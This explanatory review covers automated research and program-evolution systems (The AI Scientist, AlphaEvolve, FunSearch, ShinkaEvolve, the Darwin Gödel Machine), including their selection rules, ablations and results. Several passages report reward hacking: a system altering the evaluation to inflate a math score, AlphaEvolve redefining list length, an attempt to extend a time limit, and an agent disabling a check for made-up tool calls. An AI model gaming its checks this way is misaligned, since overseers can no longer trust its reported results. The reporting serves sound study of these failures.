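The paper tested whether a penalty on large changes between successive internal representations helps a network understand new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data. The paper also contradicted one of its own figures and left out an important reference. Yamada and colleagues considered it good enough for a workshop, but considered none of the three papers good enough for a leading conference. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80 percent of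 submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the main programme of a leading conference.

No one edited the text, code or results, but Yamada and colleagues chose three of about 40 ideas the system generated. They ran the full process several times for each idea and submitted the best manuscript. Selecting the best of several runs can make a rare success likely. If one run in ten produced an acceptable paper, someone who could recognise the best of ten runs would have an acceptable paper 65 percent of the time. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

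Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described The AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026. According to Sakana AI, the paper covers the work on both versions of the system and adds new findings.

### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler search instead of a tree. Several workers run experiments in parallel, each starting from its own best program so far. A new program replaces the old one only if it passes the correctness checks and scores strictly higher. Lange and colleagues call this a beam search, meaning one that keeps a small, fixed number of candidates. Each worker is greedy, and the variety comes from running several. The system records rejected programs but does not use them as starting points.

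The archive is kept mainly as text. Before each cycle, a worker reads its own recent ideas and results and the other workers' conclusions. This resembles Meta Agent Search, except that the worker must then modify one particular program. Lange and colleagues include an option to clear these records periodically so that old material does not bias new ideas.

A central controller manages the workers and enforces rubrics, which list the requirements for a valid experiment. In each cycle, one agent writes a testable hypothesis, a plan and the relevant rubrics, without running or changing anything. A second agent then writes and tests the code. Passing the rubrics completes the cycle's assignment, but a program that fails one can still become the worker's best program and the starting point for the next cycle. After the search, the system runs ablations on the best program overall and writes a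 paper about it.

Lange and colleagues ran 70 research projects, one for each combination of five tasks and 14 pairings of a foundation model with a coding tool. Papers from newer models tended to get higher scores from an AI reviewer, while the choice of tool made little consistent difference. Projects with better results on their task also tended to get higher review scores (correlation 0.44). No outside reviewers read these papers, so this part of the evaluation depends on the AI reviewer's scores.

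A smaller experiment tested the shared record directly on the task of improving a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. With two workers and three runs per condition, sharing conclusions sped up progress, but the difference in the best final score was not statistically significant. Two workers reached one worker's level in less than half the time, and using four brought no further benefit. The best programs raised accuracy on a held-out test from 47.8 to as much as 68.0 percent. These gains came from combining techniques that other researchers had already published.

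In another project, the system designed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat a standard method on five of seven robot-control tasks not used in the search. This is stronger evidence than a review score because it tests the algorithm on new problems, but it does not show that the idea is new. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their evaluations measures novelty, and the new system has no dedicated literature search at the idea stage, although its agents often search the web. Lange and colleagues also repeat Beel and colleagues' criticisms of the first version's novelty checks, failed experiments and poorly supported papers, again without contesting them.

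One paper did go through outside review, and a conference on artificial life accepted it with recommendations of strong accept, weak accept and weak reject. It was about training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust their weights. The paper was a joint effort in which researchers chose the topic, set up some of the experiments and checked the results. They also changed the draft's claim that the new method significantly exceeded a standard one to say that the two were on a par, and removed citations that did not support the text.

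The system also changed the evaluation on the mathematics task. In two of three runs with one pairing of model and tool, it altered how the trained model answered the test questions, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts instead of a single answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The system had been instructed to find a better training algorithm but not to keep the evaluation fixed. The evaluator did not detect the change and no rubric covered it, so Lange and colleagues found it only when they inspected the programs by hand. They compare it with the first version's attempts to extend its time limit. Because each worker continues from its highest-scoring program, an inflated score can also displace a sound program from the search.

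Stored records can help with such inspections. Lange and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of two open-source research systems by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah. The audit found biased benchmark choices, selection of results by their test scores, and undisclosed use of synthetic or reduced data. An AI auditor detected these flaws far more reliably with the logs and code than with the finished paper alone.

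## AlphaEvolve: a database of programs scored by an automatic evaluator

The AI Scientist systems need hours of experiments and an unreliable reviewer to judge a research idea. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, avoid this by working only on problems where a program can score each candidate. This evaluator can test thousands or even millions of candidates without human help. The archive, which both systems call a database, holds programs that solve the user's problem.

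### FunSearch and its islands

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors lie on a line. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for vectors of a given length.

In FunSearch, people write a fixed program, called the skeleton, that adds vectors to a set one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gives every vector the same priority. The evaluator runs the whole program and scores it by the size of the resulting set. Programs that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set never enter the database.

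The database consists of separate populations called islands, which all start from the same program. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random. It groups the island's programs by their scores on each test input, so that programs with identical results fall into the same group. It then picks group i, which has overall score s_i, with probability

p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T).

The temperature T controls how greedy this choice is. If one group scores one point higher than another, FunSearch picks it 2.7 times as often at T = 1 and 55 times as often at T = 0.25. The temperature falls as the island fills and resets after a fixed number of programs, so the search alternates between broad and greedy phases. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

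The groups work like the niches in MAP-Elites, but they are based on the programs' results instead of features chosen by a designer. A hundred programs with identical results count as one group, so they can't crowd out a program that does well on different inputs.

FunSearch usually puts two programs from one island into the prompt, sorted by score. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds an empty function called version 2, which the model fills in. The new program can combine ideas from both parents, and FunSearch adds it to the same island.

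Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best programs and deletes all the programs on the worse half. It restarts each of these islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Between resets the islands develop separately, so one early success can't take over the whole database. The reset is greedy, though, because it deletes any stepping stones on islands that have not yet produced a high score.

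For vectors of length eight, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, while the largest previously known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size. For a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a run of two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch could evolve a single Python function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file in any programming language. It also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In the published experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.

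The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some other programs, called inspirations, from the database. The prompt includes their code and scores, plus any background the user adds, such as equations or research papers. A second database holds instructions that the model has generated for its own prompts, and these evolve alongside the programs.

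The model writes its change as a list of replacements. Each contains an exact copy of some existing code and the new code to replace it. For short programs, the user can have the model rewrite all the code instead.

The new program then goes through a cascade of tests, starting with small, easy ones. It reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. If a full evaluation takes an hour and a one-minute test eliminates 90 percent of candidates, evaluating 100 candidates takes under 12 hours of computing instead of 100. The cascade can also discard a stepping stone that does badly on the early tests, before later programs can build on it.

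Novikov and colleagues describe the database only in outline, as a combination of islands and MAP-Elites meant to improve the best programs while preserving variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that keep programs diverse. According to the paper, only correct programs that rank highly return to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the model as modifying some of the better-performing programs. AlphaEvolve's database is therefore more selective than an archive that keeps every working version.

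Scoring programs on several measures can also add variety. Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved the result even when they cared about only one measure. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model a wider range of examples.

### An example: multiplying 4×4 matrices

The schoolbook method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

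Methods of this kind correspond to ways of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers, the tensor 𝒯, as a sum of R simple terms:

𝒯 = Σ_{r=1}^{R} u_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ w_r.

Each term stands for one multiplication. The vector u_r gives the weights for adding up entries of the first matrix, v_r does the same for the second, and w_r gives the weights for adding the product to the entries of the answer. A method with 48 multiplications therefore needs 48 terms, each with three vectors of 16 weights, or 2,304 weights in total.

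AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights, rather than proposing them directly. The initial program used a standard form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the sum and 𝒯.

The evaluator used the cascade to run each candidate program on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. It rounded the resulting weights to integers or half-integers to rule out numerical error. The program's scores were the smallest R it achieved for each size and the share of starting points that reached it. The second score rewarded programs that reached the current best R more reliably, even if they had not improved on it.

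The model changed the optimiser, the random starting weights and the range of settings to try. It also added random noise to help the search explore, and a penalty that pushed the weights towards whole and half numbers. The idea of seeking nearly whole-number solutions came from the researchers, who had asked for them in the prompt. The program was the result of 15 successive changes. Novikov and colleagues do not report the scores along the way, so it is unclear whether any change lowered the score and acted as a stepping stone.

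AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 that Strassen's algorithm needs in this setting. Some older methods use fewer than 49, but they do not work on blocks and so cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known counts for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

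Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. For many of these problems, each candidate program received the best construction found so far and had a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. This part of the search was greedy, because the database could hold many different programs but they all worked on the same construction.

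### Use on Google's own systems

The same method works on engineering problems if a simulator or a measurement of running time can provide the score. Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. When a machine runs out of memory but still has free processors, those processors are wasted. To reduce this waste, AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

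AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes, and the other half were held out for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

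AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel by 32 percent and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's TPU chips for AI. Other design software independently found the same circuit improvement.

These tasks left little room for a program to score well by doing the wrong thing. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, and the tiling rule does not change the calculation itself. For the attention kernel, the system compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts checked the final version.

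AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and the kernel project helped train later Gemini models faster. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each cycle of this feedback loop takes months.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company announcement from May, AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent. Outside companies use it too. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The announcement lists only successes, so it doesn't show how often the system fails.

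### ShinkaEvolve: choosing parents and rejecting near-duplicates

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several open-source systems follow a similar design. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present one from Sakana AI that aims to need far fewer samples. It publishes its rule for parent selection, which draws on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Program i has the weight

w_i = σ(λ(F_i − m)) × 1/(1 + N_i),

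where F_i is its score, m is the median score, N_i is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The system picks each program with a probability proportional to its weight.

The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. The second factor halves the weight after the first child. A program with one child therefore has a weight below 0.5, however high its score, and is less likely to be the next parent than a program with the median score and no children. Very weak programs still have almost no chance of being selected. With λ = 10, the setting in most of the experiments, a program with no children and a score 0.5 below the median has a weight of 0.007.

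ShinkaEvolve also has a check to avoid testing the same idea twice. Before it runs a new program, it converts the code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and ShinkaEvolve rejects it if it isn't. Like the novelty check in Meta Agent Search, this check compares the programs' code rather than their behaviour.

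Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on a problem that AlphaEvolve had also attempted, fitting 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in 150 samples. Its archive held 40 programs on two islands, and the migration rate was zero, so the islands never exchanged programs.

The 150-sample figure comes from a run whose evaluator allowed overlaps of up to a millionth. Shrinking every circle slightly removed the overlaps, and the result was still a record. In a separate run with an exact evaluator, ShinkaEvolve did almost as well but needed more samples. The two systems also used different language models, so the database design may not explain all of the difference in the number of samples.

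ShinkaEvolve started from another agent's solutions to programming-contest problems and improved them by about 2.3 percent on average. The new programs stayed close to the originals, which Lange and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting to the starting point. An archive whose programs all descend from one strong solution may have little variety.

### What the ablations compare

All three teams ran ablations. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested each variant of FunSearch five times on a problem related to cap sets, in which the aim is to find a complete set of a certain kind.

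| Variant of FunSearch | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the initial prompt) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If the full system and a variant were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22 percent of the time. The full system also found larger sets on average, and the largest losses came from removing the skeleton or evolution. In another test, random edits to the code did much worse than a language model, even after more than 50 million programs.

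Novikov and colleagues removed or restricted parts of AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem, with three runs for each setting. In the version without evolution, the model always received the initial program. Other versions left out the background information, stopped the prompts from evolving, allowed changes only to the loss function, or used only a small language model. They also tested the first two changes on the kissing number problem, the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every change made the results worse, but the paper shows this only as curves, without numerical values.

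The no-evolution tests show that building on earlier programs helps, but not whether keeping weak or varied ones also helps, because a greedy search builds on earlier programs too. FunSearch's single-island test comes closer to measuring the effect of keeping such programs, although even that version kept groups of programs with different results.

Lange and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve's weighted selection rule with greedy search on circle packing. Greedy search improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving and finished ahead. Always starting from the initial program was worst. Rejecting near-duplicates by their embeddings also helped a lot, and an extra check by a language model added only a little. The paper plots these results without giving numerical values. Circle packing has many local optima, which makes it a favourable case for an archive.

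The best design may depend on the problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system that uses islands. With matched settings and budgets, it beat both ShinkaEvolve and a third system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

### Reward hacking by AlphaEvolve

All these results depend on an evaluator that measures the right thing. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers. Bäuerle and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but do not count the cases.

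One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". If an evaluator counts the points in a construction by taking the length of a Python list, a program can raise its score without adding points by returning a list-like object that defines its own length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but that function must process the object the program returns. Converting the output to ordinary numbers first would block this particular exploit, but the user would have to anticipate it.

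Bäuerle and colleagues added a critique agent to catch such problems early. Users can test their set-up in a sandbox before starting a long run, and the agent checks it for weaknesses. Its prompt lists patterns that had led to reward hacks during AlphaEvolve's development. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the agent was effective at finding common hacks before the search began and that users found it helpful. They do not say which hacks, or what share of them, it caught, and they acknowledge that the evidence for tools like this is limited.

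The critique agent reviews the problem description, the initial program and the evaluator before the search produces any programs. New hacks still commonly appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Scores could also rise gradually through luck or rounding errors, without real progress.

Participants mostly found these problems by looking at the constructions and pictures of them, since the programs could be over 1,000 lines long. They often ran a short trial, corrected the evaluator and started again before a run of several days. Some added a second score as a check, such as the number of rules a construction broke.

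Making a score easier to improve can also make it less accurate. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search made little progress because the score hardly distinguished between failed attempts. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would guide the search better, but the participant warned that a 99 percent solution could be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for every missed edge, so that complete solutions would still score highest.

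Because AlphaEvolve shows the model other programs as inspirations, a trick can spread to programs that do not descend from the one that introduced it. In FunSearch, a program with an inflated score would survive the resets and could be copied onto other islands. Restarting with a corrected evaluator and a clean initial program avoids this but also discards any sound programs from the earlier run. Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how far hacks spread.

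*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), one of the papers that came out of the study, warns other mathematicians that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluator measures. Companies that rent the system face the same problem. Google Cloud provides the models, the program database and the prompts, but customers are responsible for the evaluator (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

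## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite themselves

The programs archived in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents that write their own successors, unlike the programs in AlphaEvolve's database. Zhang and colleagues released the system in May 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They reason that changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at repairing other people's software should also get better at improving itself.

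### The first agent and its tasks

The first agent has a short prompt, a foundation model and two tools. One tool runs commands in a Unix shell. The other views, creates and edits files, but only as whole files, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change a single line. The agent makes one attempt at each task and submits the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which Robeyns and colleagues also used, takes its tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent submits code changes that must pass tests it has not seen. Polyglot contains shorter programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust.

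On SWE-bench, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to modify itself. On Polyglot, it solved the exercises with o3-mini, a cheaper model from OpenAI, and used Claude only to modify itself. A Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the quality of the next self-modification depends on how well it works with Claude.

### One round of self-modification

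Each round, the system picks parents from the archive, two on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and works on them in parallel. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses each parent. On SWE-bench, o1 reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted, the hidden tests and the test results. It then proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability. Its instructions rule out changes that would help with only one project. It writes the proposal as a feature request, which the parent receives as a task to change its own code.

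The system then tests the child in stages. On SWE-bench, it first uses ten tasks to check that the child still works at all. A child that passes attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a more reliable score based on all 200. On Polyglot, there are two stages, of ten and 50 tasks.

Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. Self-modification often destroys this ability, and in the SWE-bench run only 51.3 percent of the new agents kept it.

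### What the agent cannot edit

An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the weights of its foundation model. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the search loop and benchmark evaluation are in separate files from the agent, so the rules for choosing parents and admitting children stay the same throughout. The researchers say they kept the search process fixed because their computing budget was limited, and that a coding agent could in principle improve it too.

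The o1 model decides what to improve, so the system is less self-contained than its name suggests. The agent implements the change, and this is the part of the process that can improve from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from diagnosing itself, and that they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

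### How the system chooses a parent

An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

ShinkaEvolve uses the same weighting formula, but with the median score instead of the fixed 0.5. Both systems pick each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible because they have no failed task to diagnose.

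The table applies the rule to an archive of three agents.

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one working child is enough to make the agent with a score of 0.50 a less likely parent than the untried agent at 0.40. It takes ten to make it less likely than the untried agent at 0.20. Greedy search would pick the 0.50 agent every time.

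Because the comparison value stays at 0.5, the rule becomes less selective as agents improve. An agent that scores 0.30 is 2.5 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.20 with the same number of children. For scores of 0.80 and 0.70, the ratio is only 1.08.

Weak agents can still receive most of the picks if the archive holds many of them. For example, if it holds one agent at 0.50 and twenty at 0.20, all without children, the twenty weak agents would together receive about two thirds of the picks. The second factor only partly corrects this, because it counts only children that work. If all of an agent's children are broken, its weight stays the same, and the search may keep selecting it.

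### Results

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the 200 tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where they scored 14.2 and 30.7 percent.

The lower figure for the full benchmark is the better estimate. The search used the 50 tasks to diagnose agents and to pick the winner, so some of the 38.0 percent is probably due to luck or adaptation to those tasks. The full benchmark includes the same 50, so the score on entirely new tasks may be slightly lower still.

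Zhang and colleagues report no comparable check for SWE-bench, although the benchmark contains 300 tasks that the search never used. The 200 it did use are less varied than the full benchmark, which draws on 12 projects. Of the 200, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the rest come from two other projects. The first ten tasks are all from Django.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues looked up OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. It solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks using the same Claude model, so the search had almost matched a leading human-designed agent. On Polyglot, the first agent scored below Aider, the coding assistant that The AI Scientist used, but the best agent scored well above it.

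### Six changes and two dips

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent contains six modifications. The first made the agent check its patch and try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files. The second let it view selected lines of a file, and the third let it replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. The fourth made it summarise the earlier conversation when it no longer fitted into the model's input. The fifth made the agent attempt every task three times, run the project's existing tests on each patch and ask a model to choose the best. The sixth gave the agent the previous patches and their test results before each new attempt, and used the model only to break ties between patches.

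Two agents in this lineage, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but still became ancestors of the best agent. A greedy search could not have followed this path, because an agent that scores below its parent is never the best in the archive. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, describes such weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

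The dips show that the search used low-scoring agents, but not that it needed them. The six changes are fairly separate features, so a greedy search might have added them in another order. A lower score also doesn't always mean a worse agent, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If an agent had an independent 40 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The variation is smaller if some tasks are always easy and others always hard, but a dip of a few points could still be noise. In that case, the archive would have kept a good agent despite an unlucky score, and testing agents more than once could also keep a search from discarding them by chance.

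Agent 24, which introduced text replacement, became the ancestor of many later agents. It replaced the original edit command with one that takes the old text and the new text, and works only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. It scored 40.5 percent. Agent 6, an earlier attempt at the same goal, did badly, scoring 23.3 percent. It had kept the original command and added complicated options for changing lines or individual tokens.

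Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show why a search should be able to try different implementations of one idea. But the editing tool probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. Agent 24's parent could already view selected lines, while agent 6 apparently started from the original tool. The scores also seem to come from different tests, since 23.3 percent matches 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5 percent matches 81 of 200.

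o1's feature requests for the two agents differ in detail. One is a general request for edits to individual lines or tokens, while the other specifies the new command, its two inputs and the rule about a single match. Judging by the code, the detailed request belongs to agent 24, although the paper prints it under the heading for agent 6. If so, o1 had worked out most of the design before the coding agent started.

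### Familiar tools

People had already built similar tools. In January 2025, Anthropic described a coding agent that its engineers had written by hand for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tried several ways for the model to specify edits and found text replacement the most reliable. Their tool also requires the old text to occur exactly once, and its inputs have the same names as those in agent 24's tool, old_str and new_str.

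The best Polyglot agent shows a similar overlap. Its lineage added commands to view a range of lines, replace text, insert text and undo the last edit. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had listed the same features in March 2025, when Anthropic released an editing tool for developers. The training data of one of the models may have included this design, or the names may be obvious choices. Either way, the search is better evidence that an automated system can find good existing practice than that it can invent something new.

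With a simple prompt, a shell tool and an editing tool, Anthropic's agent solved 49 percent of SWE-bench Verified. This figure covers the whole benchmark rather than the 200 tasks used in the search, but OpenHands scored about the same on both (53.0 and 51.0 percent), so the subset is probably not much harder or easier. The first agent's 20.0 percent was therefore far below what Claude could do in a simple scaffold, and most of the 30-point gain came from closing that gap.

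Some of the inherited code had defects. One modification in the lineage of the best Polyglot agent changed the insert command so that it places text after a given line. In Anthropic's documentation for its own version of the command, line 0 means the beginning of the file. The Polyglot agent's command rejects any number below 1, so it can't insert text above the first line of a non-empty file. The agent can make such an edit in other ways, which may be why the defect didn't prevent this lineage from producing the best agent.

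### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system to find out what the archive and the self-modification each contribute. The first always modified the highest-scoring agent, as in the greedy system of Robeyns and colleagues. The second kept the archive and the selection rule but had the initial agent make every modification. Zhang and colleagues compare this version with Meta Agent Search, although the initial agent edits one chosen parent instead of reading the whole archive. The third kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent from each version.

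| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy search | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed designer | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Latest version only | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Linear search gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Greedy search achieved two thirds of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks. So returning to the best agent after a bad edit made the biggest difference, and letting weaker agents become parents added another 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on Polyglot.

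In their main results, Zhang and colleagues compare the full system with linear search. This comparison exaggerates the value of keeping weak agents, because the full system can both recover from bad edits and build on low-scoring agents. The greedy version, which appears only in an appendix, separates these two advantages.

The Polyglot evidence is stronger than the full system's lead of four tasks out of 50 over greedy search suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times and report an average of 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38, 42 and 42. If greedy search varies by a similar amount, its score of 30 percent would be unlikely if its true average were close to 40. They do not report repeat runs of greedy search, so its variation is a guess.

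The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no repeat runs of the search on SWE-bench. A search can go well or badly depending on a few early edits, and testing the final agents on 200 tasks does not reduce that uncertainty. Finding a good editing tool by luck could account for much of a ten-point lead.

The full system may also score higher because it has more working agents to choose from. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the linear version and in the version with a fixed designer. The reported score is that of the best agent found, so a version that produces more working agents has more chances of a high score, even if its agents are no better on average.

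### Whether better coders are better at improving themselves

The fixed-designer version most directly tests the project's central idea, that agents get better at modifying code as their benchmark scores rise. If that is true, a designer that stays the same should fall behind the full system, and it did, by 11.0 points on SWE-bench and 10.0 on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues report that it made progress in the early rounds and then levelled off. The full system also produced a larger share of working agents, which supports the same idea.

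A plausible explanation for this is that the fixed designer had to rewrite whole files for every modification, while later agents in the full system could make small edits, retry, and compare several patches. These improvements help with any code, including the agent's own.

However, the comparison used a weak fixed designer. A more informative test would use one that had good editing tools from the start, such as Anthropic's hand-written agent. If it matched the full system, the benefit would come from having a competent designer and not from repeated self-modification. The existing results can't distinguish between these explanations.

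Benchmark scores and skill at self-modification may also diverge as agents improve. Zhang and colleagues call the link between the two a key assumption. Making three attempts at each task, for instance, could raise an agent's score without making any single attempt better.

### Tests with other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each search with other foundation models and on the other benchmark. They compared it with the first agent under the same conditions. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

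| Search that produced the agent | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

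With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved over three times as many tasks as the first agent. On Polyglot, which its search had never used, it scored within two percentage points of the agent evolved on that benchmark. This is the best evidence that the search found generally useful tools instead of tricks for particular tasks.

The first agent scored slightly lower with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the newer model did much better in the evolved scaffold. This again suggests that the first agent's tools were limiting the models' performance.

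The agent from the Polyglot search gained about one point with either Claude model. Differences this small could easily be noise, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalise. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unmodified first agent raised its Polyglot score from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, more than the search had achieved with o3-mini. Much of what the search fixed was probably specific to o3-mini.

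In another test, they ran a search mainly on Python exercises and then tried the resulting agent on other languages. It did about as well on those as an agent from a search on all the languages, and much better than the initial agent. This is an easier test than moving to another benchmark, because programming exercises in different languages have a lot in common.

Because o1 saw the hidden tests, its proposals could in principle have revealed what particular tasks required, and an agent could then have stored the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and modifications and found no sign of this. Stored answers to SWE-bench tasks would also not have helped in the transfer test on Polyglot. But o1 could still have favoured features that suit these particular tests without copying any answers, and measuring that effect would require a held-out set of SWE-bench tasks.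 In a separate experiment on made-up tool calls, one agent did raise its score by disabling the check for them.

### What a run costs

A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs with a fixed designer or with linear search cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues don't report a cost for the greedy version.

Evaluation is expensive because every promising agent has to attempt dozens of software tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so about 63 such evaluations would use up $22,000. With o3-mini, 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, which explains why the repeat runs were on Polyglot.

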